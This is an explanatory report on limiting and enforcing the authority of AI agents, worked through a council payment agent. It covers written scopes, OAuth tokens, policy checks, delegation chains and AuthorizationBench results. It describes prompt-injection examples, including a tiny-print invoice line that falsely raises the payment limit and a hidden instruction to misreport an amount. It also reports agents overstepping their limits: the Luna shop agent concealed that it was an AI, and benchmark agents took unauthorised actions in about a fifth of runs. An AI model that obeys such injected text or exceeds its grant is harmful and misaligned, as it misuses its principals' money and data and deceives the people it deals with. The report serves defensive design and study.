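A payment can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. If the agent pays a supplier's quotation laid out like an invoice, it has done the wrong task. If it matches a bill to an order that the council has since replaced, it has relied on a stale record. If it pays a genuine bill through the urgent-transfer screen, which skips the check for duplicates, it has used the wrong method. If it pays a genuine bill of $5,200, it has exceeded its authority. The paper uses "misclosure" for cases in which the agent's answer may be good but the institution cannot accept it. The paper separates misclosure from ordinary error because the remedies differ. Thinking for longer may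 help an agent correct its sums, but it cannot authorize the agent to pay $5,200.

The agent is supposed to ask at the envelope's edge and escalate outside it, but the envelope is defined as a set, so an action is either in it or not, and the definition doesn't locate an edge. In the paper's main example, an agent that rebooks business travel may hold a new fare on its own if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the price rises by no more than 200 (the example gives no currency). The agent asks about an increase close to the cap in the description, but in the sample code it acts alone up to exactly 200 and escalates above that, so no price increase leads it to ask. The council would have to define the edge itself. One sensible rule is that the agent asks when it lacks a fact, such as the date on a delivery note, and then makes the decision itself, whereas a person makes the decision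 in an escalation.

Each of the 30 payments of $4,900 belongs to D, so the paper adds a test for whole sequences. A sequence is in scope only if every action in it is in scope and the sequence as a whole satisfies a condition, G, which covers cumulative risk, the order of steps and the separation of duties. For a simple cap on money, the council can instead include the running total in the test for each payment, so that a payment passes only if it keeps the supplier's total for the month within $20,000.

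The formal version helps when the council revises a grant. If the council makes every condition stricter and does not change the set of available actions, the envelope can only shrink or stay the same. This is not guaranteed if the revision also adds an action or a tool. For example, if the council lowers the payment limit to $4,000 but also lets the agent issue refunds, it may describe the new grant as tighter even though the agent can now do something it could not before.

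The paper also proposes a way to measure how much the agent's decisions depend on the exact wording of the scope. The council would reword the scope without changing its meaning, run the agent on the same test invoices and compare the results. Suppose the agent pays 100 invoices under the original wording, and under the new wording pays 90 of those and 10 others. Its decisions differ on 20 of the 110 invoices paid under at least one wording, so the stability of the envelope is 1 − 20/110, or about 0.82. That is poor for payments, because whether a supplier gets paid should not depend on phrasing.

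### When the agent is only fairly sure

Whether a bill exceeds $5,000 is a matter of arithmetic. Whether "timber seating, 4 units" on an invoice refers to the "park benches" on the order is a matter of judgement. For such cases *Toward a Science of Intent* has a probabilistic envelope:

D^α = { a ∈ A : Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K ] ≥ α(R(a)) }

Here R(a) is a score for how serious the action is, and α is the confidence required at that score. The required confidence never falls as the score rises. The probability is the chance that all four conditions hold, given the history so far (h) and the terms of the grant (K). The council might require 95% confidence before the agent sends a query, 99% before it pays $200 and 99.9% before it pays $4,900.

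These thresholds are more demanding than they look because they apply to all four conditions together. If the agent is 98% sure of each condition and the four are independent, it is only about 92% sure (0.98^4) that all of them hold, which is too low even for a query.

The formula assumes that the estimates are calibrated, meaning that 99% of the payments rated 99% likely to be in scope really are. The paper acknowledges that such estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed, and does not specify who or what should produce them. If the agent rates its own payments, a misreading that leads it to pay the wrong bill will probably also make it confident that the payment is in scope. A dishonest supplier can also learn which wordings the agent confidently accepts.

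Checking calibration also takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 payments of a certain kind are out of scope, a clerk would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no breach. If the agent made 100 payments a day, that would be at least 30 working days of payments. Even a well-calibrated threshold accepts some breaches. If each of those 100 daily payments had a 99% probability of being in scope, the council should expect one unauthorised payment a day.

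So the council should use probabilities only where it has no exact test, as with descriptions of goods, and keep fixed limits for amounts, accounts and suppliers. IMDA similarly prefers limits that work the same way every time, and recommends extra monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

*Toward a Science of Intent* is a proposal and reports no new experiments. It leaves future trials to test whether agents with explicit envelopes exceed their authority less often. Its authors are executives at Taller Technologies, a software company whose products the paper uses as examples. They acknowledge that even when an envelope makes authority visible, a bad policy can authorise a harmful act.

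### The delegation contract

In an August 2026 article in a journal from City University of Hong Kong Press, Holmström, a professor of information systems at Umeå University in Sweden, proposes a "delegation contract" that is closer to a form a manager could fill in. It is an internal record, not a legal agreement, and has six parts: the boundaries of the task, permissions, the evidence required before the agent acts, escalation triggers, the level of autonomy, and the events after which someone must approve the arrangement again.

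Holmström starts from the finding that AI systems can do one task well and a similar-looking one badly. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on some tasks but gave fewer correct answers on another. He concludes that success at one step of a workflow is weak evidence of success at the next. Each contract therefore covers a single workflow and lists the actions within it one by one.

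His worked example is an agent that answers billing enquiries. It may send a standard reply about an invoice's status and update the code that routes a case. It may not waive fees, alter payment terms, close a complaint from a customer in hardship or make legal statements. Before it sends anything, it must have the invoice record, the account status, an approved help article and a successful match with the ledger. If the records contradict each other or the customer mentions hardship, it must pass the case to a person.

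The contract also assigns the agent to one of three tiers. In Tier 1, the agent drafts or recommends and a person acts. In Tier 2, it carries out narrow actions if specified checks pass. In Tier 3, it completes a class of routine actions without prior approval. Tiers 2 and 3 are hard to distinguish. The payment agent fits both because it acts without prior approval, but only if its checks pass. An auditor would learn much more from the list of permitted actions than from the tier.

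Holmström wants the workflow's manager to own the contract, and a senior manager to approve the tier before the agent can change records or write to outsiders. He thinks the most dangerous agent is one that has proved its skill but has no written limits, because people are tempted to give it more work. This seems right, and managers are also least likely to stop and write down the limits when an agent is already doing well.

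His template has gaps that matter for payments. It has a space for the largest acceptable harm by dollar value, type of customer and type of record, but no separate line for totals over a period, so a manager could write "$5,000" and miss the 30 payments of $4,900. It also has no line for sub-delegation, and it requires a date for the next review but no expiry date for the authority. The article supports the contract with argument and an imagined case, so there is no evidence yet on whether organisations that use it have fewer failures.

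### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework covers much more than scope. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents and has no legal force. Under its four parts, organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people accountable, put technical controls and testing in place, and give users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

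Scope belongs mostly to the first part. Before an organisation writes any limits, it should decide whether the job suits an agent. IMDA separates the factors that affect how bad a failure would be, such as access to sensitive data and whether the agent's actions can be reversed, from those that affect how likely a failure is, such as task complexity and exposure to untrusted outside data. It notes that some work is better left to software that follows fixed rules.

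An organisation sets separate limits on an agent's action-space and its autonomy. The tools and permissions determine the action-space, while the instructions and the degree of human involvement determine the autonomy. IMDA compares two programming agents. The one with more autonomy may search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but it cannot change anything. The one with the larger action-space may browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.

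IMDA starts with the agent's tools, whereas Holmström starts with the decisions the institution is handing over. The council needs both, because its finance committee can't judge a list of software permissions and its technicians can't configure software from a phrase like "genuine debts". Someone has to translate each decision into a permission, because a limit that is only written down doesn't restrict the agent.

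One of the framework's three company examples of a scope comes from Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. That limit is the sum of base salaries plus a margin, so the margin limits how much the agent can overpay. The council's daily limit similarly allows $30,000 more than the expected $120,000, but the council sets it once for six months, while Terminal 3 sets a new one each month.

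Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT support request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. By default, the drug company MSD restricts each outside vendor's agents to that vendor's own software. These companies were describing their own systems, so the examples are better evidence of how to write limits than of how well they work.

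*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners about the use of AI in software engineering. It proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the scope of an agent's authority should match the organisation's means of checking and containing it. On this view, if the scope is too wide for those checks, the organisation takes on risk, and if it is too narrow, people waste time on needless approvals.

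### Cases that nobody listed

The main objection to a written scope is that no list can foresee every case. Suppose one of the joiner's benches arrives damaged, and he sends the council a credit note for $300, which reduces what it owes him. A week later he sends a matching invoice for $4,800 for the next batch. The council owes him $4,500, but the written scope does not mention credit notes.

One reply is to forbid whatever the scope does not list. IMDA recommends that a system refuse by default any new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy. The agent then may not deduct the $300, but the rest of the process continues. Since the $4,800 invoice matches its order, the agent pays it in full and the council overpays. The rule also doesn't stop a familiar action in unforeseen circumstances, such as paying a matched invoice from a supplier whose director was arrested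 that morning. And it blocks useful work, so frustrated staff may add broad entries to the list until it no longer excludes much.

Another answer is to state the purpose and let the agent work out the rest. An agent that understands that it should pay genuine debts correctly will deduct the $300 credit note from the $4,800 invoice and pay $4,500. But the council then depends on an interpretation that it cannot check beforehand. The same purpose could lead the agent to pay a $5,200 invoice to avoid a late fee, or to split it into two payments of $2,600. Even with a specific purpose, the agent in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* sometimes went outside its scope. For these reasons, the council's scope allows the agent to hold a payment on the basis of the purpose, but not to exceed a limit. The agent can hold the $4,800 invoice because paying it in full would be incorrect, but it cannot deduct the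 $300 on its own.

The remaining option is to send the case to a person. The council's senior payments clerk reads the credit note and approves $4,500. If five cases a day are unlisted and each takes ten minutes, the clerk spends 50 minutes a day on them. If 30 are unlisted, the work takes five hours, and the clerk will be tempted to approve them without reading. The supplier also waits longer. The agent must also recognise that the case is unlisted, because no clerk will see a credit note that it files as junk mail.

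The clerk's answers can improve the scope. After the tenth credit note, the council might add a line allowing the agent to deduct credit notes of up to $500 that quote an invoice number. The agent should not infer such a rule from past approvals. *Toward a Science of Intent* warns about agents that turn a repeated routine into a habit before anyone has fixed its terms, and so keep applying an outdated approval. It also recommends measuring both unauthorised actions taken without escalation and unnecessary escalations. An agent could eliminate either one by allowing more of the other, for example by escalating every invoice.

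For payments, it is probably best to forbid unlisted actions, send unlisted cases to a clerk and use the stated purpose only as a reason not to act. The rules can be looser where mistakes do little harm. An agent that summarises committee papers for councillors could work from little more than a stated purpose, because a reader can ignore a bad summary.

### A shop with almost no written scope

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, went much further in that direction in 2026. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to an AI agent called Luna, which could "do whatever it wanted with it", according to the company's launch post, quoted by the trade site blooloop. The company's AI agents had previously run vending machines, but this had become too easy for the latest models, according to an extract from the post in Feedbagel's *Andon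 Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. SFist (2026) reports that Luna's only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. These cover the cumulative limit and the purpose in the council's table, but very little else in it.

Luna hired staff and chose the products, prices and opening hours. SFist reported that it forgot to schedule anyone to work on opening day, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that it placed large unnecessary orders. It did not tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that knowing this would make them less likely to take the job, according to a summary of the launch post in daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Luna revealed what it was only when pressed, for example when candidates asked it to turn on its camera, and that it was no more open with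 suppliers.

A written scope would have helped with some of these failures more than others. An agent whose only purpose is profit has a reason to hide that it is an AI, because that puts candidates off. One more line requiring it to identify itself as an AI would have made clear that it had no right to hide this. A spending limit on each order would have made the unnecessary orders cheaper. But the empty rota was a mistake about how to run a shop rather than a misuse of authority. The AI manager of a café that Andon Labs later opened in Stockholm made the same kind of mistake. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026), it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, an order that any sensible spending limit would have allowed.

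Luna's real authority was also narrower than the launch post suggests. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told *USA Today* that Luna had full autonomy apart from signing the lease. Moneywise repeats the quotation but adds that Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, but takes strategic uncertainties and missing capabilities to "the Board". In August, The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reported that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it while an employee kept arriving late. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs staff told it to search its memory for its own rules. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

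Andon Labs deliberately left the scope open to document what went wrong. It had no second shop with a detailed scope for comparison, so the experiment can't show how many of Luna's mistakes a longer document would have prevented. But the company evidently had limits in mind that its one-line instruction left out. People signed the lease, approved the large purchases and made the final decision on the dismissal, and an auditor with only the instruction would not have known this.

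## How are the limits enforced, and what happens when the system delegates further?

The council can write its $5,000 limit into the agent's instructions, or it can program the payment system to reject any larger payment. The instruction works only if the agent reads it correctly, still has access to it several hours later and follows it. The limit in the payment system works whatever the agent has understood, because the system compares the amount requested with $5,000.

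Suppose a printer's invoice shows $4,700 for leaflets and, on the second page, $470 in tax. The council's limit includes tax, so the $5,170 total exceeds it. An agent that checks only the first figure against the limit will request the full amount. An agent may also lose the limit during a long run if its software summarizes earlier material to save space and the summary omits the limit. Or an attacker may add a line in tiny print to the invoice, claiming that the finance committee has raised the limit to $50,000. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent will read. In each case, the payment system refuses the agent's request because it exceeds the limit.

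Ibrahim and Li of Huawei argue in *Overlaying Governance* (2026) that instructions alone cannot reliably stop prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools. The payment system's limit also fails if the agent can reach the bank by another route or edit the limit. If the agent split the printer's bill in two, both halves would pass unless the system added up all payments against the same invoice. Telling the agent the limit is still useful, because it can then send the bill straight to a clerk instead of requesting a payment that the system will refuse.

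### One payment, step by step

Suppose the joiner's $4,800 invoice for park benches arrives. The agent first proves its identity to the council's authorization server, the program that issues access. It needs its own identity because if it used a clerk's login, the payment system would apply the clerk's limits and record her as the payer.

The server then gives the agent an access token, a kind of digital pass. It does this under OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act for someone without having their password. The token names the agent and the council, lets the agent request payments, and expires after ten minutes. The server signs the token digitally so that the payment system can detect any alteration. But a thief who copies an ordinary token can use it as freely as the agent can, which is one reason to make it expire quickly. In September 2026, the US National Institute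 of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

The token only entitles the agent to ask. The agent sends the amount, the supplier, the bank account, and the invoice and order numbers, and a policy service compares them with the council's records:

| Check | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | $4,800 against a limit of $5,000 | Pass |
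| Order and delivery | An open order for $4,800 and a delivery recorded by the depot | Pass |
| Supplier | On the register and not suspended | Pass |
| Bank account | Same as the one on the register | Pass |
| Earlier payment | None against this invoice | Pass |
| Daily total | $81,600 + $4,800 = $86,400, against $150,000 | Pass |
| Supplier's total over 30 days | $9,600 + $4,800 = $14,400, against $20,000 | Pass |

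The policy service permits the payment and the payment system sends it. If the joiner had billed $6,800, the first two checks would have failed and the bill would have gone to the senior payments clerk.

The policy service and the payment system do separate jobs, so the council needs to test the connection between them. Bucci and Lu make this point in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity. They describe a common failure in which an organisation configures its rules and assumes the system will enforce them. For example, the policy service might record a refusal while the payment system sends the money anyway. Bucci and Lu also want a system to refuse whenever it can't complete a check, even during a network outage. Suppliers would then wait for their money while the policy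 service was down, but the council would avoid making unchecked payments.

Finally, the payment system records the time, the agent, the request, the version of the rules and the decision in a log that the agent cannot change. It should also record refusals, since a run of them may be the first sign that someone has tampered with an invoice.

Payments can exceed a limit on a running total if the system checks two of them at the same time. Suppose two more $4,800 invoices from the joiner arrive in the same second, when the total is $14,400. The system calculates a new total of $19,200 for each invoice and approves both. Together the payments bring the total to $24,000, which is over the limit. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the money for the first payment before it checks the second.

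### Why the system has to check again

Bucci and Lu recommend evaluating authority when an action happens, because a system that evaluates it only at the start of a session may allow actions on authority that has since lapsed. A simpler design that checked the agent at 9 a.m. and let it work until 5 p.m. would be relying on a badly outdated check by mid-afternoon. By then, the agent would have used part of the daily limit, the council might have suspended a supplier, and the agent would have read dozens of documents from outsiders, any of which could have contained a prompt injection.

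Short-lived tokens help, but they are no substitute for this. At 100 payments in an eight-hour day, the agent makes about two every ten minutes. If the payment system relied on tokens alone and the council withdrew the agent's authority just after the server issued a ten-minute token, the agent could still pay out about $2,400 at its usual pace. With a token that lasted all day, it could pay out $120,000. Neither token would show that the council had suspended the joiner, because a token's contents don't change after the server issues it.

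The council therefore needs a new check before each privileged action, meaning one that moves money, changes a record or sends something outside the council. The delay hardly matters for payments. In Ibrahim and Li's tests, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, so 100 checks would add less than a second to the day. Keeping the records current is harder, and a check against last week's list of suspended suppliers would miss any supplier suspended since then.

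Even then, Bucci and Lu point out, someone may withdraw authority at the very moment the agent acts on it. No design removes this possibility entirely, so the council should decide in advance whether a payment already on its way to the bank may finish, and how to record it.

### What NIST has proposed

In the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) propose a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to AI agents. One candidate is OAuth, which is already used by the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Others are SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity, and Next Generation Access Control, which can update its rules in response to events. The project would begin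 with agents inside an organisation and leave agents from untrusted outsiders until later.

The concept paper also proposes tracking where an agent's information came from. When making payments, the system could then reject an account number that came from an email rather than the supplier register, however convincing the email was.

But much of the concept paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie its actions to a person's approval, and what should happen to its permissions when it gains a new tool. They also ask how to protect information that becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it with other information. The payment agent might have good reason to read a self-employed cleaner's address, bank details and invoices separately, but together they show where she lives and roughly what she earns.

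Least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires, raises the hardest question. The council can apply it to a conventional payment program by listing every record the program uses, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it works. If an invoice doesn't match its order, the agent may need a delivery photograph, an old email or a contract held by another department, and nobody knows which until the mismatch occurs. Giving the agent access to everything it might need would open most of the council's files to it, but with only the usual records it couldn't process the unusual invoices.

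Ibrahim and Li think it more practical to limit the resources an agent can reach than to list all its possible actions. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, permission would be temporary and require a person's approval where appropriate. The council could combine these ideas by fixing the agent's payment rights in advance and letting it request one extra file at a time. Somebody would still have to decide whether the agent needed the file, and the agent's explanation might be the only evidence.

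NIST's later publications have not settled the question. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session listed for November. In August, NIST published a first post based on those responses, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), observing that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades.

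A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the post's ten tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. What the agent is allowed to do should stay separate from what it decides to try, and NIST warns that "guardrails alone are insufficient". These aims are sensible, but requiring minimal access doesn't help anyone decide what to grant when nobody can predict what the agent will need. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

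The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback, but it hasn't yet drafted a project description, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.) A council buying a payment agent now can use the tenets as a checklist for suppliers, but it can't yet copy a tested NIST design.

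### When the payment agent hires a document reader

The council's original scope forbids sub-delegation. Suppose the council relaxes this to let the payment agent send scanned invoices to a second AI agent that specialises in reading documents. Under the rule of attenuation, the payment agent may not give the second agent wider authority than its own.

The finance committee has authorised the payment agent to read orders, deliveries and invoices, and to pay bills of up to $5,000. The payment agent gives the document reader permission to open one scanned invoice for ten minutes and return the supplier's name, the date and the amount. The document reader can't open other invoices, make payments or delegate to another agent, so an attacker who took control of it would get access to only that invoice.

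A system can enforce attenuation by allowing an action only if every grant in the chain allows it. For a chain of n grants with scopes S₁ to Sₙ, the last agent's authority is the overlap of them all:

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

If the payment agent mistakenly authorised a helper to pay bills of up to $10,000, the helper's limit would still be $5,000, because the smaller limit applies. This rule works for limits on single actions but not for totals. If the payment agent hires three helpers and gives each its own daily limit of $150,000, no helper has more authority than the payment agent, but together they could pay $450,000 a day. All the helpers' payments therefore have to count towards the same total.

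Attenuation also doesn't guarantee that the reader's answers are true. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to report the amount as $4,900 instead of $490. The reader can't pay anyone, but it passes the false figure to the payment agent, which can. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker with no authority tricks a program into misusing its own. Here the council would probably catch the error because the purchase order shows $490. It would have less protection if it relied on the reader to confirm that a scanned delivery note was signed.

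### A formal treatment

Ibrahim and Li's framework builds on relation-based access control, which bases permissions on recorded relationships. If the head of finance is recorded as a viewer of the invoices folder, for example, she can open the invoices in it. The framework adds AI agents to the same network of relationships without changing people's existing permissions.

In this framework, an agent can open a file only if three conditions hold when it asks:

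1. A human user has permission to open the file.
2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that user to the agent.
3. The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the file.

Ibrahim and Li prove that the system will never grant an agent access without all three. For the document reader, the chain might run from the head of finance to the payment agent to the reader. If the first delegation expires at 5 p.m., the reader also loses access then, even if nobody has separately revoked it. The same happens if the head of finance resigns and the IT department closes her account, unless another authorised person has delegated to the agents. This is good security, but it might halt the council's payment process when she leaves.

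Under the framework, a delegation can expire, apply only under certain conditions, need approval from several people or limit how many more times the authority can be passed on. A depth limit of zero forbids further delegation, while a limit of one would let the payment agent delegate to the reader but stop the reader from delegating to anyone else.

In the paper's main example, a planning agent assigns one agent to read a design document and may assign another to change the software. The document contains a malicious instruction to push the project's code to production, the live version of the software. Even if the reading agent tries to follow the instruction, it can't, because it has no access to the code. The coding agent can change the software only under a separate delegation that also leads back to the user. This protection works only if every request passes through a checkpoint and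 the recorded relationships are accurate. It also wouldn't help if the reading agent led the planner to give the coding agent a harmful task that the coding agent's permissions allow.

The proof also leaves out part of attenuation, because none of the three conditions compares the reader's scope with the payment agent's. If a technician placed the reader's session in a scope covering the whole finance department, the reader could open payroll files that the head of finance can open but the payment agent cannot. Ibrahim and Li let the policy's designer define which scopes are narrower than others, and they list a formal treatment of attenuation as future work. The council would have to add the comparison between the two scopes itself.

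Tests of the framework's speed used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest test had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relationships. The median check took about 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the agents. The mean rose more, to 2.2 times its value without the agents, because a minority of checks were slow. The results suggest that the framework is fast enough for frequent checks, but the tests did not measure whether real organisations could keep so many relationships accurate.

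### Longer chains

In a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev and colleagues examine what goes wrong as delegation chains grow. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. They argue that for current AI systems, this zone covers nearly everything that does not trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction.

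Suppose the head of finance tells the payment agent to clear a backlog before the end of the year. The payment agent asks the document reader to work quickly and return only the totals. The reader does so, leaving out a handwritten note from the depot that half the paving stones arrived broken, and the payment agent pays in full. Each instruction is reasonable and each agent acts within its permissions, but the payment agent never learns about the damage, which a person reading the documents would have raised.

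Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person, which they call "dynamic cognitive friction". This would help with the paving stones, but it depends on the agent's judgement, so it has the same weakness as a limit in the instructions. They also warn that people who receive too many such requests may start approving them without much thought. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial of how often agents would raise the right cases.

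The head of finance may also be unable to see what the document reader does. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one it delegates to and send a signed report up the chain. The signature shows who sent the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the payment agent checked the reader's work properly, so Tomašev and colleagues would also have a trusted third party certify the agent's checking process.

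They also distinguish permission to do a task from permission to delegate it. An agent may be good at paying invoices but poor at judging whether another agent is trustworthy. The council could give the payment agent a list of approved document readers instead of letting it choose its own.

For long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. The first option makes sense only if a company that can pay backs the agent. The council could make the second option a fixed rule, for example by requiring a clerk's approval before any document leaves its systems.

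That boundary matters because the council has less control over a reader that someone else runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems by how much governance their agents share. If the council runs both agents, it can inspect and restrict either one. If an outside company runs the reader under an agreed set of rules, the council has only the powers those rules give it. If the payment agent finds a reader on the open internet, there may be no common rules.

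Restrictions can also be lost when one organisation delegates to another. Bucci and Lu argue that the terms of a delegation should be passed on with it, but note that organisations may represent and interpret those terms differently. For example, the council might send an invoice "for checking only" to a company whose software can record permission to read it but not the purpose. The company's agent could then keep the invoice and use it for something else while complying with every restriction its own system had recorded.

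### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a digitally signed document in which the principal sets the terms of an agent's authority. The seller and the payment company can check the terms themselves instead of relying on what the agent tells them. Google announced a standard for this, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025.

In the first version, a buyer who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact goods and price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the buyer signs an intent mandate with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent is involved and whether the buyer was present. Together, the mandates form a record that can help settle a dispute over whether the buyer authorised the purchase.

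Under an intent mandate, the head of finance could authorise the payment agent to buy replacement printer cartridges for no more than $300 by the end of June. If the agent tried to spend $400, the seller could see that the purchase was outside the mandate. Changing the figure would invalidate the mandate's signature. But the signature doesn't record purchases, so unless some other system does, the agent could present the same mandate to three sellers and spend $900.

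Google announced the protocol with more than 60 payment and technology companies. Their involvement shows broad interest, but not how many purchases use mandates or how well mandates prevent unauthorised purchases. The design also suits shopping better than the council's invoices, where the supplier has already delivered the goods and the main question is whether the council owes the money.

### What access rules miss

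All these methods work best on values a computer can compare, such as an amount, an account number or a date. It is much harder to check whether a permitted action serves the purpose of the grant.

Suppose the payment agent emails a paving contractor about a $40 difference. To explain the query, it attaches the council's full order history for paving, including the prices that rival firms charge. The access rules allow this because the agent may read orders and write to suppliers. But sharing the history doesn't help the council pay its debts, and it gives the contractor an advantage in the next round of bidding.

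The council should probably forbid attachments, but the agent might then type the rivals' prices into the message. The council could also filter messages for prices, but that would catch legitimate queries, such as one about a $40 difference. Each new rule brings the limits a little closer to their purpose, but also blocks more messages and makes more work for the clerk.

Another approach derives the permissions from the request itself. Ibrahim and Li discuss a proposal by Potti in which a language model reads the user's instructions and translates them into permissions for particular tools. An agent asked to query one invoice might then get access to that invoice and its order, but not to the rivals' prices. This would have prevented the email. However, the limit then depends on how a model interprets ordinary language, even though the system strictly enforces the resulting permissions.

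Bucci and Lu note that a credential can show that a system is allowed to perform a class of actions without recording why permission was given. The council could add a purpose field to every request, but the agent itself would fill it in. The payment agent would presumably have entered "invoice query" for its email to the contractor, which would have been accurate.

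## Do AI agents keep to the authority they are given?

Access rules leave an agent some choice. The payment agent had permission to read orders and write to suppliers, so only its own judgement could have stopped it from sending one paving firm another firm's prices. Researchers ran several large tests of agents' judgement in 2026. Agents did things that nobody had authorised in every one, though the rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose their cases.

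The council needs to know why agents overstep their authority. A better-written grant will solve most of the problem if the main cause is vague instructions, but if agents also overstep clear limits, the council needs defences that work without the agent's cooperation.

### How researchers score a breach

Most tests of AI agents measure whether an agent finishes a task or causes harm. Zhang and colleagues, who described the assistant that deleted a woman's promotional emails, built AuthorizationBench to measure whether an agent does anything its user has not authorised, harmful or not. They collected 44 real cases from online forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers, and rebuilt each one as a task in a simulated environment. They then created variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent, bringing the total to 286 tasks in ten fields,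 including finance, travel and healthcare.

Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction (I), a list of outcomes that would complete the task (C), and a list of actions that go beyond the instruction (O). A run counts as complete if the agent achieves any outcome in C, and as unauthorised if the agent takes any action in O. A run can be both, as in one task where a user asks the agent to consult a forum to find out why some code will not compile. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then gives the user the correct fix.

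A contract for the payment agent might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction (I) | Find out why the joiner's invoice does not match its order |
| Completion (C) | The agent reports that the order is for $4,800 and the invoice for $6,800 |
| Unauthorised actions (O) | The agent accepts the new price; the agent changes the order |

If the agent reports the difference and also tells the joiner that the council accepts $6,800, the run counts as complete but unauthorised. The method can miss breaches that nobody put on the list, however. If the agent reports the difference and forwards the joiner's bank details to another supplier, the run still counts as authorised.

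An AI model reads the record of each run and decides whether any listed action took place. A person who labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with it on 97. In one of the other three, a user had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person counted the extra details as going beyond the instruction, and the model did not. Both readings are reasonable, so some of the uncertainty in these figures comes from ambiguity in the instructions, and even a perfect judge would not remove it.

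### One run in five

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model at a low and a high setting for how much it reasons before acting, and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). Each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs.

The agents took an unauthorised action in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at the high setting in OpenAI's harness, although each model completed about 95% of its tasks. Across the 24 configurations, there was no correlation between how often an agent completed its tasks and how often it exceeded its authority. A council that checked only whether the agent had dealt with its invoices could not tell whether it had kept to its authority.

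More reasoning made little difference overall: the models overstepped at a rate of 19.3% at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one. But GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less when it reasoned more (13.9% instead of 17.0%), while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6% instead of 16.2%). So the council can't assume that paying for more reasoning will make an agent overstep less.

The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. In one version, an outsider had planted a malicious instruction or a forged approval in the material the agent would read. In the other, the pressure was ordinary, such as a proper procedure that took longer than a forbidden shortcut, an old instruction that still seemed to apply, or someone without authority who made an unauthorized step sound reasonable. Agents overstepped their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary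 pressure and 17.6% of runs with planted instructions or approvals.

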